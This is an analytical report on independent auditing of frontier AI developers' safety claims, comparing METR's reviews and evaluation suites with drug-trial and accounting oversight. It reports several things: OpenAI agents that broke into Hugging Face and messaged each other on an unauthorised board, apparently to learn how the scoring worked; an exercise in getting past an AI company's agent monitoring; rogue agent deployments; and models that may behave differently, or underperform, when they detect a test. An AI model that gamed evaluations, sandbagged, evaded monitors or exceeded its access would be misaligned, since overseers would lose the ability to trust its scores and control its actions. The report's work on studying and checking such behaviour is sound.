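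Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who knows about deleted runs now has to wonder whether it is safe to tell an evaluator. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud, and requires audit committees to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It does not protect staff who take the same information to a private evaluator.

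## Outside reviews of AI developers' confidential evidence

Some evaluators had examined AI companies' confidential evidence well before the disputes over editorial control and staff contacts in autumn 2026. METR has done the most of this work. It lists 22 of its reviews and model evaluations, dated between March 2023 and September 2026, in its *Featured Research*. The developer took part in 19 of them, and the other three concern Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. METR takes no payment for these reviews, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

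### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) for how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The auditor takes less on trust at the higher levels and examines the whole company, including models that only staff use. At the top level, AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

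Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

In the invented example, a checker near the bottom of this scale would rerun the scoring code on whatever results file the developer supplied. A checker at the top could show that nobody had deleted 40 awkward tasks from the file. One with read-only access to the compute logs would fall in between.

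The levels describe how confident the auditor can be, not how much evidence the public gets to see. Several people at METR and Apollo Research co-wrote the paper, so evaluators helped design the scale that rates them. Even so, the scale puts the best current practice on its lowest level.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that month, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Such a claim would usually rest on low scores on tests of AI research, but the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of this kind, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

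The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have received 16 answers of "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

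Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Even if all these explanations are true, the final count can still be misleading. Suppose 20 of 100 patients on a drug and 20 of 100 on a placebo are diagnosed with heart attacks, and a quarter of the diagnoses in each group are wrong. A sponsor that rechecks every diagnosis will count 15 heart attacks in each group. If it rechecks only the patients on the drug, it will correct only the errors that hurt its case. Every correction will be right, but the sponsor will count 15 heart attacks on the drug and 20 on the placebo, and a useless drug will appear to prevent a quarter of heart attacks.

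Nobody followed up with the 11 employees who had given the reassuring answer, though some of them may have misread the threshold as too hard, just as five people had misread it as too easy. If three of the 11 had done so, a follow-up with everyone would have ended with three employees who thought the model met the threshold, instead of none.

METR classed the selective follow-up as a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five people hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. That rating seems generous to Anthropic, because the reported result depended entirely on those conversations. Before the follow-up, nearly a third of the sample had declined to call the threshold unlikely.

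Anthropic had also miscounted. One of the five never directly answered that the chance was below 50%, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The correct count after the follow-up was 15 employees who put the chance below 50% and one who did not answer. The error is like recording a patient who dropped out of a drug trial as a success.

METR had other doubts about the survey:

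- Its title and opening line told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a stricter tier of safeguards. A heading then asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had in fact slowed them down by 19%.
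- Employees may not have used the new model for long enough to know what it could do with better tools.
- Sixteen people is a small sample.

Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but METR also pointed out that this left a gap, because partial automation could be dangerous too. If models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if humans still chose the direction.

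METR eventually agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. Its own tests of the model persuaded it, along with the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

This is a sensible way to reach a conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it can't help anyone decide whether to release a model. The evidence from months of public use exists only because Anthropic had already released it. Similarly, a drug regulator couldn't justify approving a drug on thin evidence by pointing out that few patients had died since.

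The review was also slow by industry standards. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. By then it had to warn readers that its conclusions did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings carry explicit conditions and expire when those conditions no longer hold, and METR's warning partly meets that recommendation.

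METR handled corrections more openly than financial auditors, who don't disclose in a clean opinion what the company fixed first. It published one review of the report as it stood and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, such as correcting the count, and told readers to rely on the first. Anthropic could have vetoed both reviews, but it had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable.

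METR did two of a checker's tasks fairly well. It compared Anthropic's claim with the question behind it and noticed that the Risk Report had left out the word "modest", which made the survey seem to rule out slightly more than it did. It also established that the count was wrong. METR did not test the records. It found Anthropic's summaries generally consistent with what the company had told it in correspondence, but that only compares one company account with another. The review fits AAL-1.

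### Testing the models directly

METR also reviews Anthropic's reports on *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model's autonomous actions contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted versions of the report. METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's claims on trust, and that its methods would not work if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

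In March 2026 METR reviewed the equivalent report on Opus 4.6 and again read the full text (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version, and METR judged the cuts against four criteria, including their scope. This kind of review takes little effort, and it lets readers who can't see a passage at least learn whether an outsider who has seen it thinks the company had a good reason to remove it.

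For the *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR ran its own tests, so it could rely less on what companies told it. The assessment covered mid-February to mid-March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR also included the results of an exercise inside Anthropic in which it had tried to get past the company's monitoring of its AI agents.

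METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but couldn't have made it hard to shut down. METR expected this to change within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

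An evaluator that runs its own tests avoids the problem of deleted rows, because it knows how many attempts it started. But if METR's tasks and a developer's sealed suite gave different results, readers would still need someone to check the sealed suite. The evaluator also has to trust that the model it received is the most capable one and is tested with a good harness.

METR disclosed the compromises it made to get four companies to take part. Any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its information, so the public can't tell whether a fifth company began and dropped out, much as doctors couldn't tell how many antidepressant trials had failed. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little to do with its main question. Leaving out weak claims is normal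 caution, but readers lose more from the lack of comparisons because they would like to know which company is most at risk.

The *Frontier Risk Report* goes beyond AAL-1 in one respect, because METR assessed how whole companies use AI instead of assessing a single product. METR still relied on the companies for most of the facts about internal use and monitoring.

### Reading the agents' own messages

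METR and Redwood Research did a different kind of check at OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

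This review comes closer to an inspection of source records than any other METR did in 2026. A table of passes and fails from the same evaluation would not have shown the board. The review also resembles the FDA's inspections after a complaint and shares their weakness, because it began only after something had gone wrong. It explained one incident but could not show how often other agents had behaved the same way.

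At one minute each, 70,000 messages and files would take one reader about 29 working weeks. METR used one of OpenAI's own models for the investigation. Brundage and colleagues suggest a related use of AI, in which a model summarises or analyses material that is too sensitive for the auditor to see.

Both uses depend on whose model does the reading. A developer can ask its own model to review its risk report, and the model may well find errors that employees missed. But the developer trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decides which of its comments to act on, so readers should treat the result as an internal review.

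An outside checker can test an AI reader by planting mistakes. In the invented example, it could replace 30 transcripts of real failures with altered copies in which the model clearly succeeds, then ask the AI reader to find every wrong mark among the 620 failures. If the reader finds 27 of the 30, it catches about 90% of such mistakes. If it also finds nine real mistakes, there were probably about ten in total. This estimate is reliable only if the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones, so a person should still read a random sample.

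### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

In its review of the February report, METR warned that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and METR published its report on 5 November.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, sample tasks, computing power used for training, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews within an agreed scope that excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

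The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number for each model. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also drew on evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

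| Source | Estimated speed-up | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, before the report | 1.15 to 1.3 times | What he expected for 2026 |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times | Anthropic's estimate |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Anthropic's estimate, without the newest internal models |
| METR's calculation from the index | 1.9 times | Rise in test scores, including the newest internal models |
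| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 | Improvement on well-specified tasks |
| Anthropic staff, October | About 12 times | How much more productive staff felt |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than the Haiku card's because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models had finished training between July and October. Anyone working from public models alone would have seen less acceleration. The FDA has the same advantage over journal readers, because it also sees unpublished trials.

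The figure of 12 came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, and METR treated it as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate for individual staff, the company would not necessarily be moving 12 times faster. If AI did half of a project 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times faster. Earlier in 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR was sceptical even of that.

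Measuring the acceleration was easier than explaining it. METR had the figures for training compute, so it could confidently rule out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR stressed that the 80% figure was very uncertain and that other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

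The ratio also depends on how fast the index rose before October 2025. If it rose by 10 points a year before then and rises by 19 now, the ratio is 1.9. But if those earlier years were unusually slow and the normal pace was 13 points, today's pace is only about 1.5 times normal. METR said it might have overestimated the acceleration because of an unusually slow start, and because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. It also said it might have underestimated the acceleration, because the index had sometimes understated models' effects in the real world and some growth rates seemed to have risen further very recently.

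METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic's redactions. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of part of the public version, includes METR's admission that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence, and METR's own team disagreed about some of it. METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

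There is some reason to trust that judgement, because according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration and the evidence had to change their minds. However, the two Anthropic researchers METR worked with most closely collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. They were probably the best-informed people available, but an auditor who let the client's accountants do some of the analysis would have to redo that part. METR's published list of what it saw doesn't include transcripts or server logs, so it probably took the test scores as Anthropic recorded them.

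Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious, because the danger METR was measuring would grow if other developers copied the methods.

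McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". It isn't obvious which answer would suit Anthropic. A company about to sell shares to the public might like investors to hear that its research has doubled in speed, but it would also have to meet whatever duties come with the threshold. In its analysis, Anthropic should use the same index, starting date and treatment of unreleased models as in its earlier estimates, or explain any change.

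The investigation seems close to AAL-2 in its access to non-public information, but it covered only one question about one company, much less than the broad assessment of risks that AAL-2 requires. Readers get a well-informed opinion but little of the evidence behind it.

### The public and private August reports

Alongside the November report, METR published a review of the risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. The public version was 186 pages long and unusually frank. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered the length a moderately positive sign, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

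METR could test that condition because Anthropic gave it a private version of the same report and other internal data. According to Scripps News, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A public reader could have read all 186 pages without discovering this, because they could not see what had been left out. Peter Lurie's group at the FDA found the same problem when it compared companies' press releases with the rejection letters that prompted them.

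This comparison may be the easiest one for other developers to copy, because many of them already write a full internal assessment and a shorter public one. An evaluator who reads both can say in a sentence whether the public version gives a fair impression of the private one, without access to models, logs or staff. The comparison doesn't show whether the private version is true. Its usefulness also depends on timing. METR's verdict came about three months after the public report, by which time Anthropic had trained newer models.

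### Four assessors inside OpenAI

The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 promise longer and closer work than most of these reviews involved. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire may see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine.

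| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss after the main training, and how to improve them |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers |

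Apollo's assignment is the most like an audit, because it starts from four claims that the evidence could contradict. According to Mowshowitz, the claims are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Some of these claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. A single transcript could refute the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use. To support it, Apollo would need complete records and a good way to search them. If one session in 100,000 contained an attempt, a random sample of 300 sessions would have about a 0.3% chance of including one, so Apollo would have to look for suspicious sessions deliberately. OpenAI is helping by giving Apollo flagged behaviours and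 access to the monitoring systems. But the flags come from OpenAI's own monitors, which are part of what Apollo is supposed to assess, so Apollo will also need to search sessions that the monitors did not flag.

None of the four is assigned to recompute a capability score. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so its claims about Astra's skill at AI research, including the 32 bugs out of 41 that placed the model below its threshold, are outside the announced scope. Transluce comes closest because it will examine OpenAI's own tests, but those measure behaviour rather than ability. The access described in the agreements would probably be enough to recompute a score if OpenAI added that task. A checker would need the evaluation data, the scoring code and the right to publish its findings on the score.

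Most of the criticism has been about access to people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, called this access very narrow, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which cites NPR. She pointed out that, besides being limited in whom they may talk to, the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, where employees discuss problems informally. At Anthropic, METR could at least use the results of Slack polls, though it gave them little weight. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

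Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees with Korbak that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the earlier, stronger pledge. The assessors' work can't be given an assurance level until they publish. On paper, their access to data could support AAL-2, but the limits on conversations leave them more dependent on the company's own account than AAL-2 is meant to allow.

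## Where a secret AI suite differs from a drug trial or a set of accounts

The evidence that drug reviewers and auditors examine, such as blood test results and invoices, doesn't change when they examine it. AI tests are less dependable, because a test can be compromised once its contents have been seen, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. However, someone checking an AI evaluation can rerun the whole experiment, which no drug regulator can do.

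### Careless testing produces low scores

A drug company usually wants its trial to find an effect. If patients forget their pills, the drug looks weaker, so the company has a good reason to run the trial carefully. A developer trying to rule out a dangerous capability has no such reason, because a missing file or a short time limit in the test lowers the model's score, which is the result the developer wants.

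Drug regulators have the same problem with *non-inferiority trials*, in which a company tries to show that its new drug is worse than an established one by no more than a set *margin*. Suppose 80% of patients with a bacterial infection recover on an established antibiotic, 30% recover without treatment, and the margin is ten points. A company tests a new pill that does nothing. In a careful trial, the pill's recovery rate is 50 points lower than the antibiotic's, so it fails. But if the clinics diagnose carelessly, nine in ten patients might have a virus from which 95% recover whatever they take. The recovery rates are then 93.5% on the antibiotic and 88.5% on the pill, a gap of only five points, so the pill passes if the trial is large enough.

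FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) is the American edition of a guideline for the United States, Europe and Japan. It defines *assay sensitivity* as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A finding that one drug beats another proves that the trial could detect a difference, but a finding of no difference does not. The guideline warns that companies may have a much weaker incentive to prevent errors in trials meant to show no difference. It is still current, and a newer EMA draft on non-inferiority trials refers companies to it.

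Several of the faults that E10 lists have close equivalents in AI testing.

| Fault that hides a drug's effect | Equivalent on a sealed suite |
|---|---|
| Patients don't take the drug | A safety filter blocks the model's answers |
| Patients are unlikely to respond to any drug | Tasks are impossible because a file is missing |
| Patients don't have the disease | Tasks don't require the skill in question |
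| Assessors expect improvement and record it | Graders expect failures and don't reread them |

Safety filters have already distorted published scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came with filters that screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. The system either refused a flagged prompt or passed it to a weaker model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when the weaker model's answers were included, and 56% when refusals were counted as failures.

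Filters on AI engineering could do the same to a sealed suite of research tasks. The developer's argument would then be circular, because it would use the effect of the safeguards as evidence that the model doesn't need them. The checker should therefore insist on testing a version without filters. The newsletter's objection that such a score describes a model the public can't use is fair for product comparisons, but a threshold concerns what the model can do.

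### Controls that ought to succeed

E10's remedy is to add a group in which the trial ought to find an effect. A three-arm trial compares the new drug with both a placebo and an established drug. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial can detect an effect, so a poor result for the new drug is evidence against it.

Study 329 compared paroxetine, the older drug imipramine and a placebo in depressed adolescents. In the reanalysis, neither drug beat the placebo. By E10's reasoning, either both drugs fail at that age or the trial couldn't have detected one that works. Imipramine was a doubtful control because there was little evidence that it helped adolescents. Depression is also on E10's list of conditions in which effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo, which may explain some of the negative trials that Turner's group counted.

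A developer that says its model lacks an ability is most like a company that says its drug lacks a side effect. To test the company's claim, E10 recommends that the trial ordinarily include another drug that does cause the side effect. A checker of the invented suite can do something similar in several ways.

The easiest check is to submit known solutions. Every task comes from a problem that someone has already solved, so the checker can run the scoring code on each original fix, and all 200 should pass. This could expose unsolvable tasks, such as the ten in the earlier example whose removal raised the score to the threshold.

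Testing with known solutions confirms that the scoring works, but not that the model had what it needed to find the answer. To check this, a person could attempt some of the tasks through the model's harness. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on its puzzle games before launching ARC-AGI-3, and people could solve every game, so a low score on that test can't mean that the games are impossible. Volunteers for research tasks are harder to find, but one researcher could attempt 20 tasks in a month at a day each.

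The checker can also rerun an older model whose score it knows. Suppose the developer's previous model scored 30% on the suite, but scores 24% with the new model's harness. Two runs of 1,000 attempts rarely differ by more than four points by chance, so something in the new setup is probably lowering scores. If it also removed a fifth of the new model's passes, that model's true score is 47.5%, not the measured 38%.

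A stronger model would be the most direct control, but the tested model is often the strongest one the developer has. A competitor may have a better one, but using it would mean sending the competitor secret tasks. The developer can at least run its own model at higher effort settings. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. If the score on a sealed suite is still rising at the highest setting, it partly reflects the developer's limit on effort.

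E10 also puts the burden of proof on the company. In a non-inferiority trial, the confidence interval has to exclude any difference as large as the margin. If the 1,000 attempts in the invented example are independent, the score of 38% has a 95% interval from 35% to 41%. That interval includes the 40% threshold, so the developer hasn't ruled the capability out. It would need a score of 37% or lower. Running too few attempts widens the interval, which makes it harder for the developer to rule the capability out. The rule doesn't protect against a broken harness, which shifts the whole interval downwards, so the controls are still necessary.

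### Reading the tasks can spoil them

FDA reviewers can study every patient's record without making the trial less reliable, but a test task that leaks into a model's training data is permanently unreliable.

This can happen without any outsider. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of its August 2026 risk report, with access to internal documents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review found that a mechanism for keeping material out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

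Knowing what kind of task a test contains may help a developer almost as much as knowing the tasks themselves. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's score two weeks earlier. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though nothing shows that it trained on the actual tasks. On Witness, a researcher's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with two other models. The teams that train a model are likely to know what their company's sealed suite contains, so they could raise the model's score in the same way without meaning to.

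Leakage usually raises scores, which works against a developer hoping for a low one. If a model fails a task it has already seen, it probably can't do that task. But after a score of 44%, the developer could say that the model had remembered some answers and use this as an excuse to drop those tasks. The checker should accept this only if a search of the training data finds the tasks.

Outside testers have the same worry about their own tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks for ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test. ARC Prize calls the first set "semi-private" because it runs commercial models on it, so the tasks pass through the companies' servers. The second set is for its competition, and very few people can see it. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain any data from its tests, releases a new version about once a year, and checks whether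 models do suspiciously well on the hidden tasks compared with the public ones. When Anthropic insisted on keeping all Fable 5 prompts for 30 days, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests. Its results page now lists Fable 5 scores for the first two versions of the test but none for the third.

Checking a developer's own suite is easier, because the tasks are already on the developer's servers and reading them there adds little risk. The risk comes from the checker's tools. For example, pasting transcripts into a rival company's chatbot sends the tasks to that rival. A model with downloadable weights, running on a machine with no internet connection, would keep the tasks secret without relying on the developer's own model to read them. It would probably miss more mistakes than the developer's model, but the checker could plant mistakes and count how many it misses.

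### Running the experiment again

A checker who doubts an AI score can run the same model on the same tasks the next day, from the same starting point. A regulator that doubts a drug trial can ask for another, but that requires new patients and takes years. In the rivaroxaban study, FDA scientists could remeasure the stored plasma, but they couldn't give the same volunteers their first dose again.

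A checker that reruns an evaluation produces its own transcripts, so it can skip much of the work of tracing records back to their source. It needs the exact model version, all the tasks and scoring code, the harness, and enough computing power, but it doesn't need to know how the model is built. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR's six-person team has company computers and the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators, but not details of model architecture. A team with that access could start the runs on the developer's servers, so neither the model nor the tasks would have to leave the company.

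The developer also has to keep the tested version available, because companies retire models and adjust filters. A rerun on a changed model does not check the original result.

ARC Prize has the most experience of outside runs on hidden tasks. It keeps the tasks and the developer keeps the model, so neither has to hand over its secret permanently. It runs the model through the developer's online service, using testing code that anyone can read, and publishes replays of ARC-AGI-3 games. Donors, who include AI companies, get no access to hidden tasks and can't delay results. A panel of outside academics reviews the method, though not each score. When ARC Prize announced the scheme, it said the scheme was needed because scores reported by developers or third parties often use different tasks and prompts, so nobody can compare them.

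Rerunning an AI evaluation can be expensive. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but its 12 runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, and about $360,000 in total. Those are retail prices, and a developer would pay less to run its own model. But sealed research tasks can take hours each, so a rerun may still be a serious expense for a nonprofit evaluator unless the developer or a shared fund pays.

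ARC Prize uses a single run, which is enough to tell 17.5% from 62.7% but not 38% from 40%. Suppose the invented suite gave 380 passes out of 1,000 the first time, and the checker reruns it and gets 410, or 41%. Two honest runs could easily differ by that much. Together they give 790 out of 2,000, or 39.5%, with an interval from about 37% to 42%, which includes both 38% and 40%. To measure a score near 38% to within two points, the checker needs about 2,300 attempts, or 11 to 12 on each task.

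Rerunning the tasks can't reveal ones that the developer removed. If the developer hands over 200 tasks and doesn't disclose the other 40, every rerun will produce about 38%. The checker still needs the dated deposit or the compute logs.

### When the model recognises a test

Some patients' blood pressure rises when a clinician measures it. Doctors can correct for this with home measurements, and the rise is not aimed at producing a particular result. An AI model, however, may pick up clues that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and change its behaviour.

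Researchers at Transluce, one of the four groups that now assess OpenAI, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this was no longer visible in newer models.

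A model that did worse on research tasks when it suspected a test would defeat most of the controls above, though the experiment doesn't show that models do this. The known fixes would pass, the older model would score the same as before, and the tested model's low score would look sound to everyone, including the developer. It is also harder to assume that models take a test at face value now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company, apparently to learn how an evaluation was scored.

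Drug trials use blinding because, as E10 explains, patients who know they are on the new drug may expect a benefit and so report better results. A checker can't stop a model from guessing that it is being tested, but it can vary the clues by making half of the 1,000 attempts look like a formal test and half like an ordinary request from a colleague. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about six percentage points between the halves. This comparison won't reveal a model that recognizes both versions as tests, because it will score the same on both.

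Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that sampling real use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. That objection is stronger for predicting whether a model will someday do something dangerous than for measuring how well it fixes bugs, which staff ask it to do every day. A checker could collect 100 bugs from last month's ordinary work and see how many the model fixed. If it fixed 60% at work and 38% in the suite, the suite's bugs may be harder, but the developer would have to show that.

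### No agreed meaning for the score

If a customer pays a software company $12 million on 1 December for a year's service, the company can count only about $1 million as revenue by the end of December under American accounting rules. Any competent auditor will give roughly the same answer, and an investor can compare the company's revenue with a rival's. Accounting still leaves room for judgement, for example about how many customers will never pay, but the company can't choose its own definition of revenue.

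AI developers decide for themselves what their thresholds mean. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had rewritten two of its thresholds in its August report. The one for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. It may have had a good reason for the change, but a reader who sees "below the threshold" in both February and August would be comparing two different claims.

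Even when a score is fixed, reviewers can disagree about what it implies for risk, whereas an auditor doesn't have to ask what a dollar of revenue is evidence of. In its review of the February report, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but marked itself "uncertain" about whether this was enough to call the risk low. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, on the theory that models would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally one that compared progress in several fields.

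It could take years to agree on what research automation means, but a checker can do useful work before then. American accountants face the same problem when a client asks them to examine something for which no suitable criteria exist. They can't give an opinion on it, but they can carry out procedures agreed with the client and report what they found. Someone checking an AI evaluation could likewise report that they reran the scoring code, read 92 transcripts and found one mistake, without saying whether a score of 38% is safe. Readers would then have a reliable score, even if they disagreed about what it implied.

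### Reviews that finish after the next model

The FDA aims to decide on a drug with a new active ingredient within ten months of accepting the application, or six months if the drug would be a major improvement. Accepting the application can take another two months, and the drug doesn't change in the meantime.

OpenAI releases new models at shorter intervals than that. ARC Prize's *Results* dates GPT-5.6 to 9 July 2026, GPT-6 to 2 September, GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September and GPT-6.2 to 17 November. It also lists seven Anthropic models between June and November. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index had changed 17 times since February 2024, and that a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks.

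When METR's nine-week review of the February risk report appeared, it didn't cover Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had announced in April, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

AI tests can also go out of date within months as models improve, unlike the blood pressure monitors used in drug trials. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated in March that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. A suite without enough long tasks can't support a much more precise estimate. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% on 9 July to 100% on 17 November, though partly because the harness changed.

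Some of the delay is avoidable. Much of a first review is spent learning how the suite works, agreeing on access and arguing over wording. A checker who stayed on could do this work only once. Each new model would then require a rerun, a comparison with the logs and about 46 hours of reading, which a small team could finish in a week. METR's November study of Anthropic came out a week after the work ended, because METR had spent the previous 11 weeks inside the company.

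A verdict can also cover more than one model. METR's conclusion applied to Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model, so Anthropic could release a weaker model without a new review but would need one for a stronger model. This works only if someone other than the developer decides which model is stronger, and the developer waits for that decision before release.

### A reviewer who can't refuse

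The FDA's reviewers can take ten months because the company can't sell the drug until they finish, but no American law makes an AI developer wait for evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists four things evaluators need, beginning with expertise and independence. Infobae reports the other two as sufficient access and the freedom to publish. The list doesn't include the power to stop a release. Apollo Research has warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

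Auditors can't stop a company from doing anything either. Their opinion matters because the SEC generally won't accept accounts that receive an adverse one. An AI evaluator could have similar influence if others attached consequences to its verdict. For example, government departments could refuse to buy a model whose sealed score no one had confirmed, or insurers could charge more to cover it. A reviewer without a veto is also easier to invite. The FDA's history also suggests that a veto doesn't guarantee officials will listen to the statisticians.

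The EU's AI Act goes further, at least on paper. It lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and require a company to restrict or withdraw one that poses a serious risk. Enforcement is due to start in August 2026.

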